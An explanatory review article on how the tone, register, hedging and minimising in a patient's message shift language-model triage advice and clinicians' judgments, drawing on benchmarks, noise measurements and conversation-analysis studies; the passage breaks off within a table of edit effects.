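# How the wording of a situation changes language model judgments

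## What changes, and what stays the same, when a situation is told in another register?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for judgments as well as facts, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, whether a message is a threat, or who was in the wrong in a quarrel. Two people with the same problem may describe it in different moods and vocabularies, and the model may give them different answers. Much of the research on this effect concerns medicine, where a different answer can delay a necessary hospital visit or prompt an unnecessary one.

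In an invented case, a 58-year-old has had tightness in the middle of the chest for two weeks. It comes on when they climb two flights of stairs, goes away within five minutes if they rest, and never comes on at rest. Doctors take this pattern seriously because it is typical of angina, chest pain caused by a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Here are five ways of telling this case.

| Telling | Text |
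|---|---|
| Clinical | 58-year-old with a two-week history of central chest tightness, provoked by climbing two flights of stairs and relieved within five minutes by rest. No symptoms at rest. |
| Casual | hey so im 58 and for 2 weeks now the middle of my chest goes tight when i do two flights of stairs. sit down and its gone in 5 min. never get it just sitting around |
| Alarmed | Please help, I'm terrified. I'm 58 and for two weeks the middle of my chest has gone tight when I climb two flights of stairs! It goes within five minutes if I rest and I never get it at rest, but I'm so scared. |
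| Hedged | I'm 58 and I think for about two weeks the middle of my chest has perhaps gone tight when I climb two flights of stairs. It seems to go within five minutes if I rest, and I don't think I get it at rest. |
| Minimising | It's probably nothing and I feel silly asking. I'm 58 and for two weeks the middle of my chest has gone a bit tight when I climb two flights of stairs. It goes within five minutes if I rest and I never get it at rest. |

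All five versions mention the age, the two weeks, the stairs, the five minutes and the lack of trouble at rest. The clinical and casual versions differ in register, a variety of language tied to a situation or audience. "Provoked by" belongs in a referral letter and "hey so" in a text message. The alarmed version adds "terrified", "so scared" and an exclamation mark. These additions convey affect, the emotion a speaker shows in the wording, which may differ from what the speaker feels.

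Hedging marks a statement as uncertain, with words such as "I think", "perhaps" and "seems to". Minimising presents a problem as less serious than the reported facts suggest, with words such as "probably nothing", "silly" and "a bit". People easily confuse the two. A patient who says "I think it started two weeks ago" is unsure about the date but isn't playing down the problem, while "it's only a twinge" plays down the problem without expressing doubt. Patients also do the opposite of minimising, working to show that a problem is worth a doctor's attention, a quality conversation analysts call doctorability.

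### Surface form, stance and content

Studies of rewording often mix differences in surface form, stance and content. Surface form is spelling, spacing, punctuation, script and slang. Writing "2 weeks" instead of "two weeks" gives a doctor no new medical information. *Script Gap* (2025) offers an unusually clean example of a change in surface form alone, taken from triage, the decision about how urgently a person needs care and at what level. People who write in Indian languages may use the native script or Roman letters. For one message reporting stomach pain and fever three days after colon surgery, changing only the script changed the model's triage label, although the model interpreted the message equally well in both scripts.

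Stance is the speaker's attitude to what they report, including their emotion, how certain they are and whether they play it down. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, is designed to isolate stance. A simulated patient reveals the symptoms of a case one message at a time, in a particular style. An anxious patient exaggerates the condition and a dismissive one downplays it, but the correct urgency label is the same whatever the style.

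Content is the facts themselves. It changes when a retelling adds or drops a symptom, a number or somebody else's opinion. If the person with the tight chest adds "my husband says it's heartburn", the symptoms are the same, but the reader now has the husband's diagnosis to weigh. A model that then gives calmer advice may be responding to that diagnosis rather than to the tone.

Rewording a situation in another register can easily change its content. Suppose a researcher wants a casual version of a patient's report of chest tightness on the stairs that eases with rest, and writes "chest's been playing up on the stairs lately". "Playing up" could mean pain, palpitations or a wheeze, "lately" could mean two days or two months, and the relief with rest is missing. A second attempt, "i get proper puffed on the stairs", replaces tightness with breathlessness, which is a different symptom. A third,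 aiming to sound natural, adds "had to stop halfway with the shopping", and now the doctor learns that the trouble limits ordinary life. A model that answers these versions differently may be responding correctly to the differences in content.

The versions in the table also differ somewhat in clinical content. "A bit tight" is less tight than "tight". "I don't think I get it at rest" is a weaker denial than "no symptoms at rest", and tightness at rest would make the case more urgent. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' triage recommendations with those of physicians, has the same problem. Its instructions for producing an uncertain version of a patient's message call for "I think", "maybe", "possibly", "a bit" and "a little", with the clinical facts left unchanged. "Maybe" expresses uncertainty, but "a bit" reduces the reported severity. The instructions also describe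 the target language as "uncertain/anxious", which allows the new version to add emotion as well as uncertainty.

*HerHealthEval* (2026), a test built on women's health concerns, does more to separate wording from content. It presents one concern in canonical, clinical, lay, indirect or hedged, and emotional forms. A further version deliberately omits relevant detail, and the researchers analyse it separately to test whether the model detects that it needs to ask for more. But some of the forms they count as preserving the meaning arguably change it. One turns "I have irregular menstrual bleeding" into "something about my cycle feels wrong", which could also describe pain. Another adds a duration, describing the cycle as abnormal "for months".

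A retelling can keep every original fact and still add new ones, so checking that the original facts survive is not enough. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retold 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinical voice and in two patients' voices, one full of worries about money and work and the other full of family and tradition. An automatic check confirmed that all the original facts were present, and three physicians who read 300 of the retellings flagged no missing or altered facts. But the patients' versions were 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as the clinical ones. Between 79% and 94% of them, depending on the voice and on which model did the judging, added at least one detail that could change the diagnosis or treatment, such as a home remedy or an exposure. So did 23% to 61% of the clinical retellings.

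Singh and colleagues therefore state that their retellings are not minimal pairs, which are two versions of a case that differ in only one feature. A minimal pair is easy to make for a typing error but close to impossible for a register, because a register consists of several features that occur together. For example, a frightened patient is unlikely to write exactly like a referral letter except for the word "terrified".

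### Why the wording matters in practice

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than a case needs, and over-triage means recommending more. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) points out that under-triage may delay needed care, while over-triage sends people to seek care unnecessarily and adds to the load on emergency departments.

A model that gave all five people in the table the same advice would show invariance, which means giving the same judgment across retellings that keep the relevant facts. An invariant model can still be dangerously wrong, as it would be if it told all five to take an antacid and forget about it. When a speaker's tone is itself evidence, it is one of the relevant facts, so a model can change its judgment in response to it and still be invariant.

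Many people now depend on these judgments. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and 18% to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. These users type in their own words, but according to Singh and colleagues, researchers almost always test clinical models on cases that clinicians wrote for other clinicians. Hua and colleagues add that earlier triage tests give the model a complete case description at once, whereas a real patient may start with "I feel dizzy" and supply the rest later. A good score on such a test is evidence about the first row of the table, but only weak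 evidence about the other four.

### Why the same words can get different answers

A model can give different answers to the same message, so anyone who wants to know how the alarmed wording affected an answer has to account for that variation first.

The reason is how a model produces text. It splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then makes a weighted random choice among them, adds the chosen token to the text, and repeats. A verdict such as "See a doctor today" is produced in the same way. If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, an early random choice can affect both the rest of the reasoning and the verdict.

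A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at a temperature of zero the software should always take the most probable token, so the output should repeat exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that the output of commercial services may still vary. One cause is that a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the server adds up numbers. Rounding then makes the totals differ very slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation on several kinds of chip and found that it hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matters for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Repeated runs should therefore agree more often on clear-cut cases than on close calls.

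In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's clinical judgments vary when the same case is run repeatedly. In August 2026 they ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a simulated hospital workflow, from triage to prescribing, on a model that the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. They looked at six yes-or-no decisions per case. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on a given decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt supplied no criteria. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same in all ten runs, so all the disagreement came from the other 21.

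Across six models, four of them small enough to run on a laptop, the average rate of disagreement ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and model size did not predict it. At temperature zero, the disagreement vanished in three of the four laptop models. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, accessed through a commercial service, still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, ran 500 cases through Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature zero, and the answers differed in only 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%). Because these rates vary so much, a study has to measure noise with the same model, settings and question it is testing, rather than rely on a figure from another study.

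The usual measure of a wording effect is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the judgment changes between two tellings. If 9% of judgments flip between the calm and the alarmed version, but 9% also flip between two runs of the calm version, the alarmed wording may have had no effect.

Suppose the model recommends urgent care with probability *p* for the calm telling and *q* for the alarmed one. Two runs of the calm telling disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is that telling's noise rate. One run of each telling disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which is the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the flip rate equals the average of the two tellings' noise rates plus (*q* − *p*)², so a shift of 10 percentage points in the chance of urgent advice adds only 1 point to the flip rate.

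The problem is worse when a case is evenly balanced. If *p* is one half, the flip rate is one half whatever *q* is. A minimising version could reduce urgent advice from half of all runs to none, and the flip rate would still be the same as noise alone produces. A flip rate no higher than the noise therefore doesn't prove that wording made no difference. The direction of the changes is more informative. Noise moves judgments up and down equally often, whereas an effect of alarm should move more of them one way. A researcher can test for that imbalance across many cases, even with one run per telling, but the test can miss an effect that raises urgency in some cases and lowers it in others.

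A change larger than run-to-run noise is not necessarily caused by alarmed wording, because models also change their answers when the text is merely paraphrased. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. They then tested changes of gender, added hedges and more expressive language on two Llama 3.1 models from 2024, using three triage questions. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced changes larger than run-to-run noise, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the changes from a paraphrase of matching size.

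A fair test compares the alarmed telling with a calm paraphrase that changes about as many words, because the amount of rewording can itself affect how often judgments flip. On the smaller Llama model, flips on whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from altering 5% of the tokens to altering 60%. Even this comparison is imperfect because, as Yang and colleagues concede, no rewording of a case is guaranteed to keep its meaning. A paraphrase that turns "tight" into "uncomfortable" has altered the symptom, and some of the flips it causes will be correct responses to a different case.

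## How do patients present and play down a complaint, and how do clinicians respond?

The minimising version of the chest-pain case begins "It's probably nothing and I feel silly asking." People open requests for help this way for reasons that may have little to do with how ill they are. Sociologists and linguists have identified many of these reasons from recordings of patients talking to doctors. A doctor or model that took "probably nothing" as an estimate of risk would treat the case as a little less urgent. Fewer studies measure how much a patient's manner influences the doctor, but the effects can be large.

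### How researchers study real complaints

Most research on how patients talk uses conversation analysis. Analysts record ordinary visits instead of asking people how they talk, transcribe the hesitations and overlapping speech as well as the words, and study the transcript turn by turn. John Heritage and Douglas Maynard, the editors of *Communication in Medical Care* (2006), credit the transcription notation to the conversation analyst Gail Jefferson. It marks silences to the tenth of a second, because a pause before an answer can matter as much as the answer.

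To show that a remark was a complaint or an apology, an analyst needs evidence from the conversation, above all from how the other person responded. McCabe and Healey (2018), in *Miscommunication in Doctor–Patient Communication*, contrast this approach with research in which outside observers sort utterances into categories chosen in advance. Heritage and Maynard (2006), in *Problems and Prospects in the Study of Physician-Patient Interaction*, illustrate a problem with such categories. One influential scheme separated task-focused remarks from emotional ones, so a coder who heard a patient ask "Doctor, am I going to die?" had to classify it as either asking for an opinion or showing tension, though the question plainly does both. "It's probably nothing" may also do two things at once.

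Jeffrey Robinson's *Soliciting patients' presenting concerns* is a study of 182 recorded visits to primary care doctors in the United States and Britain. In one visit, a doctor reading the patient's notes remarks that the patient's ear is popping. The patient agrees, suggests a build-up of fluid or wax, and adds, "But today's not as bad." After a second and a half of silence, the patient mentions that the trouble began a week or two ago. Later the doctor asks about drainage, and the patient answers, "Only with cue tips", meaning cotton swabs. The patient doesn't mention that the drainage is dark orange until the doctor asks about the colour.

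"Not as bad" and "only" both make the problem sound smaller, though both may be accurate. "Not as bad" also comes before the doctor has heard much about the problem. A listener who stopped there would not have learned about the discharge.

At a follow-up visit about a sore arm, the doctor asks another of Robinson's patients "How is it?", and the patient says it is fine, "still a bit sore" but all right now. The doctor has asked for a comparison with last time, so "a bit" simply answers the question. In an opening line to a stranger, the same words can keep the speaker from sounding dramatic. A reader can often tell the two uses apart from the preceding turn, but not from a list of minimising words.

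### Showing that a problem is worth a doctor's time

Patients rarely just name a symptom. In their chapter of *Communication in Medical Care*, Heritage and Robinson describe how patients also try to show that the problem is "doctorable", or worth a doctor's attention. Patients must decide to come before they can be sure of this, since finding out is the doctor's job, so they give reasons for the visit even when nobody has asked for any.

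A woman in Robinson's recordings plays down her pain and makes a strong case for her visit within seconds. When the doctor asks what he can do for her today, she replies with the modest "some shoulder pain" and goes straight on to "the reason I'm here". A couple of years ago she had a frozen shoulder on the other side and needed surgery. Now this one is starting to get stuck, and she wants to stop it before it gets fully stuck. The doctor responds with the technical name for frozen shoulder.

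Heritage and Robinson describe several ways of accounting for a visit, and the person with the tight chest could use any of them. "I'm wondering if it's angina" presents the tightness as a possible medical condition. "My daughter made me ring" attributes the decision to seek help to someone else rather than to the patient's own nerves. The patient can also say they waited: "I gave it two weeks to settle." This tells the clinician how long the symptom has lasted, but it also offers evidence that the patient doesn't run to the doctor at the first twinge. A clinician who took the delay as a sign that the pain must have been mild would be misreading it.

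Parents also try to justify medical visits for their children. In *How communication affects prescription decisions in consultations for acute illness in children*, Cabral, Horwood and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies covering 1,032 consultations. They found that parents established doctorability, meaning that the problem warranted medical attention, by telling stories of extreme or abnormal events and appealing to the clinician's expertise. The need to justify a visit can therefore make people play a problem up as well as down. It may lead a parent to describe the worst night of a child's cough, or a patient to apologise for coming.

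*Combining patient talk about internet use during primary care consultations*, an analysis of consultations and interviews, reports that patients use what they have found online to assert that their problem merits a doctor's attention, but are careful about how much of it they disclose so that the visit runs smoothly. *Demonstrative Suffering*, a study based mainly on video recordings of general practice, examines how patients use gesture to show their suffering and sometimes even rekindle the sensation as they describe it. It treats these displays as one way patients try to legitimise seeking professional help.

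### Laughter and "at first I thought"

Jefferson first studied troubles-talk, the way people tell one another about their problems, in non-medical conversations between friends and relatives. She noticed that the person describing a problem often laughs and the listener does not. Someone might say, "I can't even get up the stairs now, heh heh," and a friend might reply in a serious voice, "Oh no, since when?" The laugh shows that the speaker is coping, a stance Jefferson called troubles-resistance. By replying seriously, the friend still acknowledges the problem and shows a readiness to hear more. Laughing along would risk treating the problem as a joke.

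Heritage and Maynard argue that people carry such habits into the doctor's office. In *Laughter as a patient's resource*, Haakana (2001) found that laughter in Finnish primary care typically comes from the patient, and the doctor does not join in. Patients often laugh when they reject the doctor's understanding of the problem in favour of a more troubling one. A hypothetical patient, asked whether the tightness is mild, might say, "Well, heh, I did have to sit down on the stairs." The laugh comes as the account gets worse, and it shows that the patient knows correcting a doctor is delicate.

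Haakana also found patients laughing when they first explained why they had come, if they presented the problem as untypical or strange. An odd complaint may need extra justification, and by laughing the patient acknowledges the oddness before the doctor can. Laughter in either position is not good evidence that the patient feels well.

Jefferson also observed that people reporting extraordinary events often mention an ordinary first guess that turned out to be wrong. A witness to a shooting, for example, may recall that "at first I thought it was a car backfiring." Mentioning the guess shows that the speaker doesn't go about expecting disasters, which makes them more believable when they report one.

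In his chapter of *Communication in Medical Care* on how patients describe discovering a symptom, Timothy Halkowski found the same pattern in doctors' offices. The person in the chest-pain case might say, "At first I thought it was indigestion, but then it came on every time I took the stairs." The patient comes across as someone who looks for an ordinary explanation and abandons it only when it no longer fits the facts. Halkowski also describes patients who report noticing a symptom several times before taking it seriously: "I felt it on Monday and thought nothing of it, and on Thursday there it was again." This account presents the patient as someone who paid attention to the symptom only because it kept coming back, rather than someone who was anxiously checking for symptoms.

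The device is easy to misread because the patient is the one who mentions the harmless explanation. A patient who says "At first I thought it was indigestion" no longer believes it. A hurried note that reads "patient thinks indigestion" reverses the meaning, as would a careless paraphrase in a study of language models.

The restraint can continue after the examination. Heritage and Maynard report that patients who receive an unwelcome diagnosis regularly refrain from commenting on how bad it is, partly to avoid seeming self-pitying, so their silence at that moment may be stoicism.

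### The fear of making a fuss

Llanwarne, Newbould and colleagues (2017), in *Wasting the doctor's time?*, studied the same behaviour from the patient's side. Between August 2012 and July 2014, four researchers interviewed 52 patients from 12 general practices in England. Each patient watched a video of their own recent consultation and stopped it to comment. The interview questions did not cover wasting the doctor's time, but patients brought it up so often that the team studied it separately.

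Janet was 96, had recovered from cancer and took several tablets a day. She said of her doctor, "I never bother him with anything silly." Jack, in his late seventies, had gone in feeling "pretty rough" but worried that it was only indigestion and that he "might have been making a fuss". Charlotte, a younger woman, had abdominal pain, and her doctor had referred her for a scan. She called the pain "just a discomfort" and wondered whether doctors would take her for a hypochondriac.

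Many of the patients contrasted themselves with other people, who supposedly did waste doctors' time, but few could explain what counted as wasting it. Martha, the mother of a toddler, said she had taken her son to a pharmacist first, partly to reassure herself that she would not be wasting the doctor's time, and the pharmacist sent them to the doctor. Posters telling people when not to see a doctor left her "trying to work out if you're a timewaster or not". Official advice was no clearer. Llanwarne and colleagues quote a National Health Service website where patients could read that minor illnesses cost the service over £2 billion a year, and also that it was perfectly reasonable to see a doctor for reassurance.

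Patients therefore have to show that a problem merits attention without seeming to fuss about it. If they say too little, the doctor may send them home, and if they say too much, they may look like the time-wasters they have heard about. Llanwarne and colleagues trace a version of this dilemma to the sociologists Bloor and Horobin, who wrote decades earlier that doctors want patients to know which symptoms to bring in, yet defer to the doctor's opinion once they arrive. A patient who says "It's probably nothing, but it comes on every time I climb the stairs" addresses both risks, because the first half guards against seeming to fuss and the second half gives the doctor evidence of a problem.

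The interviews have limits. Llanwarne and colleagues recruited only from practices that scored in the bottom quarter nationally for doctors' communication, although the patients rated the filmed consultations highly. Forty-five of the 52 patients described themselves as White British. The team could not interview people whose fear of wasting time had kept them at home. An interview can show that a patient was afraid of fussing but not that the fear changed what they said to the doctor, for which the recordings are better evidence.

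### Does playing down a problem mean it is mild?

None of these studies compared the final diagnoses of patients who minimised their symptoms with those of patients who did not. People with trivial complaints may well say "it's probably nothing" more often than people with dangerous ones. But the recordings and interviews provide another explanation that is sufficient by itself, which is that apologising for a visit is polite and protects the patient's standing as a sensible person. According to Llanwarne and colleagues, many patients had doubted whether they should go, but none felt in the end that their symptoms had been trivial. Minimising is therefore often social conduct, and weak evidence that the problem is mild. A specific pattern, such as tightness on the stairs that goes away with rest, should count for much more than the fact that the patient plays it down.

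Patients also differ in how much of the same worry they reveal. In *Patients With Worry* (2005), 100 primary care patients imagined having chest pain and chose, from videotaped options, what they would most likely tell their doctor. They could give the symptoms alone, add a clue to an underlying fear, or state the fear openly. Seventeen chose the symptoms alone. Choosing a videotaped line is different from talking to a real doctor, but the result suggests that a worried person can sound flat and factual.

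Even a sincere report of mild or moderate pain is a poor guide to danger. An article on chest pain in Patient Care Online, a site for clinicians, reproduces pain scores that Hofgren and colleagues collected from 856 patients, 426 of whom were having a heart attack. On a scale from 0 to 10, about 27% of the patients with a heart attack rated their pain at 5 or below, compared with about 35% of the others.

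### The same script in two styles

*Evaluating Chest Pain* (Birdwell et al., 1993) tested whether experienced doctors see past a patient's manner to the facts. Birdwell and colleagues randomly assigned 44 internists, specialists in the general medical care of adults, to three groups. Two groups watched videos in which the same actress played a patient with chest pain and spoke the same script, but she was histrionic in one video and businesslike in the other. The interviewer was neither seen nor heard, and the questions appeared as text on the screen, so only the patient's manner differed between the videos. The third group read a verbatim transcript.

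After the interview, each doctor named a probable cause and estimated how likely the patient was to have coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. They all then received the same laboratory results, made a second estimate and recommended further tests. The two videos led to very different judgments.

| Judgment | Businesslike video | Histrionic video |
|---|---|---|
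| Suspected a cardiac cause after the interview | 50% | 13% |
| Estimated likelihood of coronary artery disease after the interview | 20% | 10% |
| Estimated likelihood after the laboratory results | No significant difference between the videos | No significant difference between the videos |
| Would pursue a cardiac workup | 93% | 53% |

The emotional performance made the doctors less likely to suspect a heart problem. Alarm may push some listeners towards recommending more urgent care, but doctors can also take it as a sign of anxiety or exaggeration and discount the symptoms that come with it. This evidence gives patients some reason to worry that showing fear will make them seem less credible.

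After the laboratory results, the doctors' risk estimates converged but their decisions still differed, and nearly half of those who had seen the histrionic patient still wouldn't pursue a cardiac workup. The first impression may have kept influencing their decisions after it stopped influencing their estimates, or the estimates may still have differed by too little for a trial of this size to detect. A researcher who had asked only for a probability would have concluded that the patient's style no longer mattered. Researchers studying a language model could make the same mistake if they ask for a risk estimate but not for a recommendation.

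The groups were small. The percentages fit 14 doctors for the businesslike video and 15 for the histrionic one. If those counts are right, 7 of the 14 and 2 of the 15 suspected a heart problem, and 13 and 8 would have pursued a workup. If style made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in first impressions at least that large in about 1 in 20 such trials. The study also used only one actress and one script. Comparing the two videos can't show whether the histrionic manner lowered the doctors' suspicion or the businesslike manner raised it. Answering that would require a neutral version, such as the transcript.

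Because the histrionic actress changed only her delivery and not her words, the trial also isolates the effect of voice and face, which typed messages lack. A patient who types "I'm terrified" has changed the text, and *Sense and Sensitivity*, the 2026 comparison of physicians and models, comes closer to that case. Birdwell's result is over thirty years old, but Patient Care Online still lists basing a patient's care on their level of anxiety among the common mistakes with chest pain.

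### When a parent names the illness

Work on antibiotics for children shows another way that phrasing can affect a doctor's decision. Tanya Stivers, a conversation analyst, compared how parents introduce a child's illness. In a symptoms-only presentation, such as "He's been coughing for three days and his nose is running", the parent claims that there is a problem but leaves open what it is and whether it needs treatment. In a candidate diagnosis, such as "I think he's got bronchitis", the parent also suggests what the problem is. According to Heritage and Maynard, who review this research, a parent who names a bacterial illness asserts that the problem is treatable and may imply that the treatment should be an antibiotic.

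Cabral and colleagues also list subtler ways for parents to suggest a diagnosis. Parents can describe symptoms that imply one, as a parent might by saying "he's coughing up thick green stuff," or mention one as background information, as in "we kept him off school in case it was strep." Doctors announced a diagnosis when parents had described symptoms without suggesting one, but if parents had offered or implied a diagnosis, doctors responded by confirming it or ruling it out.

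Heritage and Maynard report that doctors were significantly more likely to believe that a parent wanted antibiotics when the parent opened with a candidate diagnosis. This belief was often wrong. Among parents who had said in a survey before the visit that they expected an antibiotic, equal numbers opened with and without a candidate diagnosis, so the opening was not a reliable sign of what a parent wanted.

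Doctors' beliefs about what parents want are associated with large differences in treatment. Heritage and Maynard cite a study by Mangione-Smith and colleagues of inappropriate prescribing for viral illnesses. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 62% of cases when they thought the parent wanted them, and in 7% when they did not think so. What parents reported wanting did not significantly predict prescribing. Doctors who thought the parent wanted antibiotics also diagnosed middle ear infections more often (49% against 13%), as well as sinusitis (38% against 5%).

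These findings are observational, so they don't establish what caused what. A doctor who finds a red eardrum may both diagnose an infection and assume that the parent wants it treated. Parents may also be more likely to suspect an ear infection when their child has one. But differences between the children wouldn't explain why the doctor's guess about what the parent wanted predicted prescribing when the parent's own answer did not.

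A candidate diagnosis, like the husband's opinion that the chest tightness is heartburn, is information a doctor is entitled to consider, not only a way of wording the complaint. But the antibiotic studies involve diagnoses such as bronchitis, which are reasons to treat, so they can't show how far a reassuring diagnosis from the patient, such as heartburn, lowers a doctor's concern.

### What clinicians say back

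Cabral and colleagues found clinicians also playing down complaints, using language that made children's illnesses sound normal or minor. A nurse on a telephone advice line, for example, assured a caller that a temperature of 37 was "normal", and that at 37.4 the child was probably a little uncomfortable but all right. Some doctors used such language during the examination to prepare parents for leaving without antibiotics.

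Parents try to show that the illness justified the visit, and this reassurance can suggest that it did not. They may then press their concerns or ask for more information, which clinicians sometimes take as a challenge to the diagnosis or a demand for antibiotics. Cabral and colleagues recommend that clinicians check what parents expect instead of inferring it.

The wording of a doctor's questions affects how much patients reveal. Heritage and Maynard report that "What can I do for you today?" gets answers four times as long, on average, as a question that already states the complaint, such as "Sore throat and runny nose for two days, huh?" In another study, doctors asked patients whether they had "some" other concerns or "any" other concerns they wanted to address. Asking about "some" concerns reduced the number left unaddressed by up to half, while asking about "any" had no effect.

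Wording can be tied to doctors' decisions even when written criteria are supposed to control them. Heritage and Maynard describe a study by Elizabeth Boyd of telephone calls in which doctors reviewed proposals for ear-tube surgery in children and decided whether an insurer should pay. Some reviewers began with a bureaucratic opening, asking for specific missing information. Others began with a collegial one, asking an open-ended question about the case. The odds of approval were three times as high after a collegial opening, and the difference remained when Boyd controlled for other factors. Reviewers who already meant to approve may have been friendlier from the start. But if the criteria alone had determined the decisions, the style of the call should not have predicted the outcome.

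### When the caller isn't sure

In an emergency call, the caller usually isn't the patient and has little reason to worry about making a fuss, but may not know what they are seeing. In the minutes after a cardiac arrest, when the heart has stopped pumping blood, many people still gasp or make odd sounds. This agonal breathing doesn't keep them alive, but a bystander can easily mistake it for normal breathing.

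In *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) listened to 375 calls to Western Australia's ambulance service from the first half of 2021. Call-takers had treated every case as a cardiac arrest, and ambulance crews confirmed an arrest in 320 (85%). The researchers did not know which cases were confirmed when they sorted the callers' descriptions into 23 categories, from "dead" and "not breathing" to gasping, snoring and "strange noises".

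In 32 calls, the caller answered at some point that the patient was breathing, but 22 of those patients were in cardiac arrest. Almost half of the 32 callers also said at another point that the patient was not breathing. Another 56 callers were unsure whether the patient was breathing, and 43 of those patients were in arrest. Many other descriptions were too rare to support much of a conclusion. Gasping, for instance, came up in 11 calls, of which 7 were arrests.

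Perera and colleagues included only calls that the call-taker had already judged to be arrests, often, presumably, because of something else the caller had said. Their figures therefore don't give the chance of an arrest when a caller says "yes, he's breathing". They also can't show how many arrests call-takers miss when the description sounds mild, or whether different wording would have changed a call-taker's decision. The team counted "I think so" as "yes" and "I don't think he's breathing" as "no", so the results don't separate hedged answers from confident ones.

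The dispatch service's protocol lists phrases that should count as signs of an arrest in an unconscious patient, such as "gasping for air" and "making funny noises", and tells call-takers to accept "reasonable equivalents". It also treats uncertainty about an unconscious person's breathing as grounds for assuming an arrest. Here "I'm not sure" makes the case more urgent, because nobody has established that the person is breathing, whereas in everyday talk it can make a claim sound weaker and a problem less pressing. So the right response to a hedge depends on which fact is in doubt and how bad it would be to guess wrong.

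### From the consulting room to a typed message

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to messages typed to a chatbot. The studies of recorded consultations are often small, and most come from a few countries. Of the 13 that Cabral and colleagues reviewed, eight took place in Britain or the United States, one each in Australia, Finland, Italy and the Netherlands, and one did not state its location. Each study covered between 2 and 360 consultations. Cabral and colleagues judged most of the studies credible as accounts of the conversations they recorded, but usually rated their transferability to other settings as low or unclear. What counts as fussing surely varies between cultures. It may also vary with who pays for care. Llanwarne and colleagues suggest that patients may worry more about wasting the doctor's time in a country that promises free care to everyone from a limited budget.

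Some of these devices should carry over to typed messages better than others. "At first I thought it was indigestion" and "my daughter made me ask" work as well in writing as in a surgery, so a test designer could include either in a patient's message without making it sound unnatural. A pause of a second and a half or a hand pressed to the chest is lost. Laughter might become "haha" or "lol", but neither Jefferson nor Haakana studied whether typed laughter has the same effect.

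When someone consults a chatbot instead of a doctor, the most serious loss may be the doctor's follow-up questions. The patient with the popping ear said that things were "not as bad", and the doctor learned about the orange discharge by continuing to ask. Someone who sends a chatbot one message and acts on the reply may never mention such a symptom unless the model also asks questions.

People may also have less reason to apologise to a machine. No other patients are waiting, and many of those in the 2026 survey by Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam turned to chatbots for health information that they were uncomfortable talking about. If people say "I feel silly asking" out of embarrassment, they might say it less often to a chatbot than to a doctor. But Heritage and Maynard argue that people keep their conversational habits in the clinic, and they may also keep them when typing to a chatbot.

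## How far do tone, hedging and typing errors move a model's medical advice?

The most direct evidence on typed messages comes from Abinitha Gourabathina's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *The Medium is the Message* (June 2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited patients' messages, trying to leave the medical facts unchanged, and counted how often models' advice changed. The group's September 2026 benchmark, *Sense and Sensitivity*, gave edited messages to physicians as well as models. The results seem to point in opposite directions. News coverage of the 2025 paper was about models telling sick people to stay at home, while in the 2026 benchmark, models recommended care that people didn't need.

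### Nine ways to edit a message

Gourabathina and colleagues took messages from two collections. The first, OncQA, pairs GPT-4's summaries of invented cancer patients with a question from each patient. The second contains posts to a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. After the team removed cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically, 61 cancer cases and 147 posts remained.

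A small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote each message in four ways: it swapped the patient's gender, removed any mention of gender, added hedges, or added dramatic language. Simple scripts made five more versions, with exclamation marks in place of full stops, all capitals, all lower case, typing errors in 3% of the characters, or stray spaces and line breaks. In one case, a woman on immunotherapy for melanoma has had a rash on her arms and legs for a few days and asks whether the treatment is causing it. The dramatic version opens with "Oh god". The hedged version adds "I think", "perhaps" and "maybe", and ends with "I'm not sure."

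Four models from 2023 and 2024 replied to the messages: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Llama-3-8B then made three yes-or-no judgments about each reply: whether it advised the patient to manage at home, whether it advised a visit to a clinician, and whether it called for a resource such as a test or a referral. The team ran every message three times. The figures below, in percentage points, are the rate at which these judgments changed when a message was edited, minus the rate at which they changed between runs of the unedited message.

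| Edit | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Hedging | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
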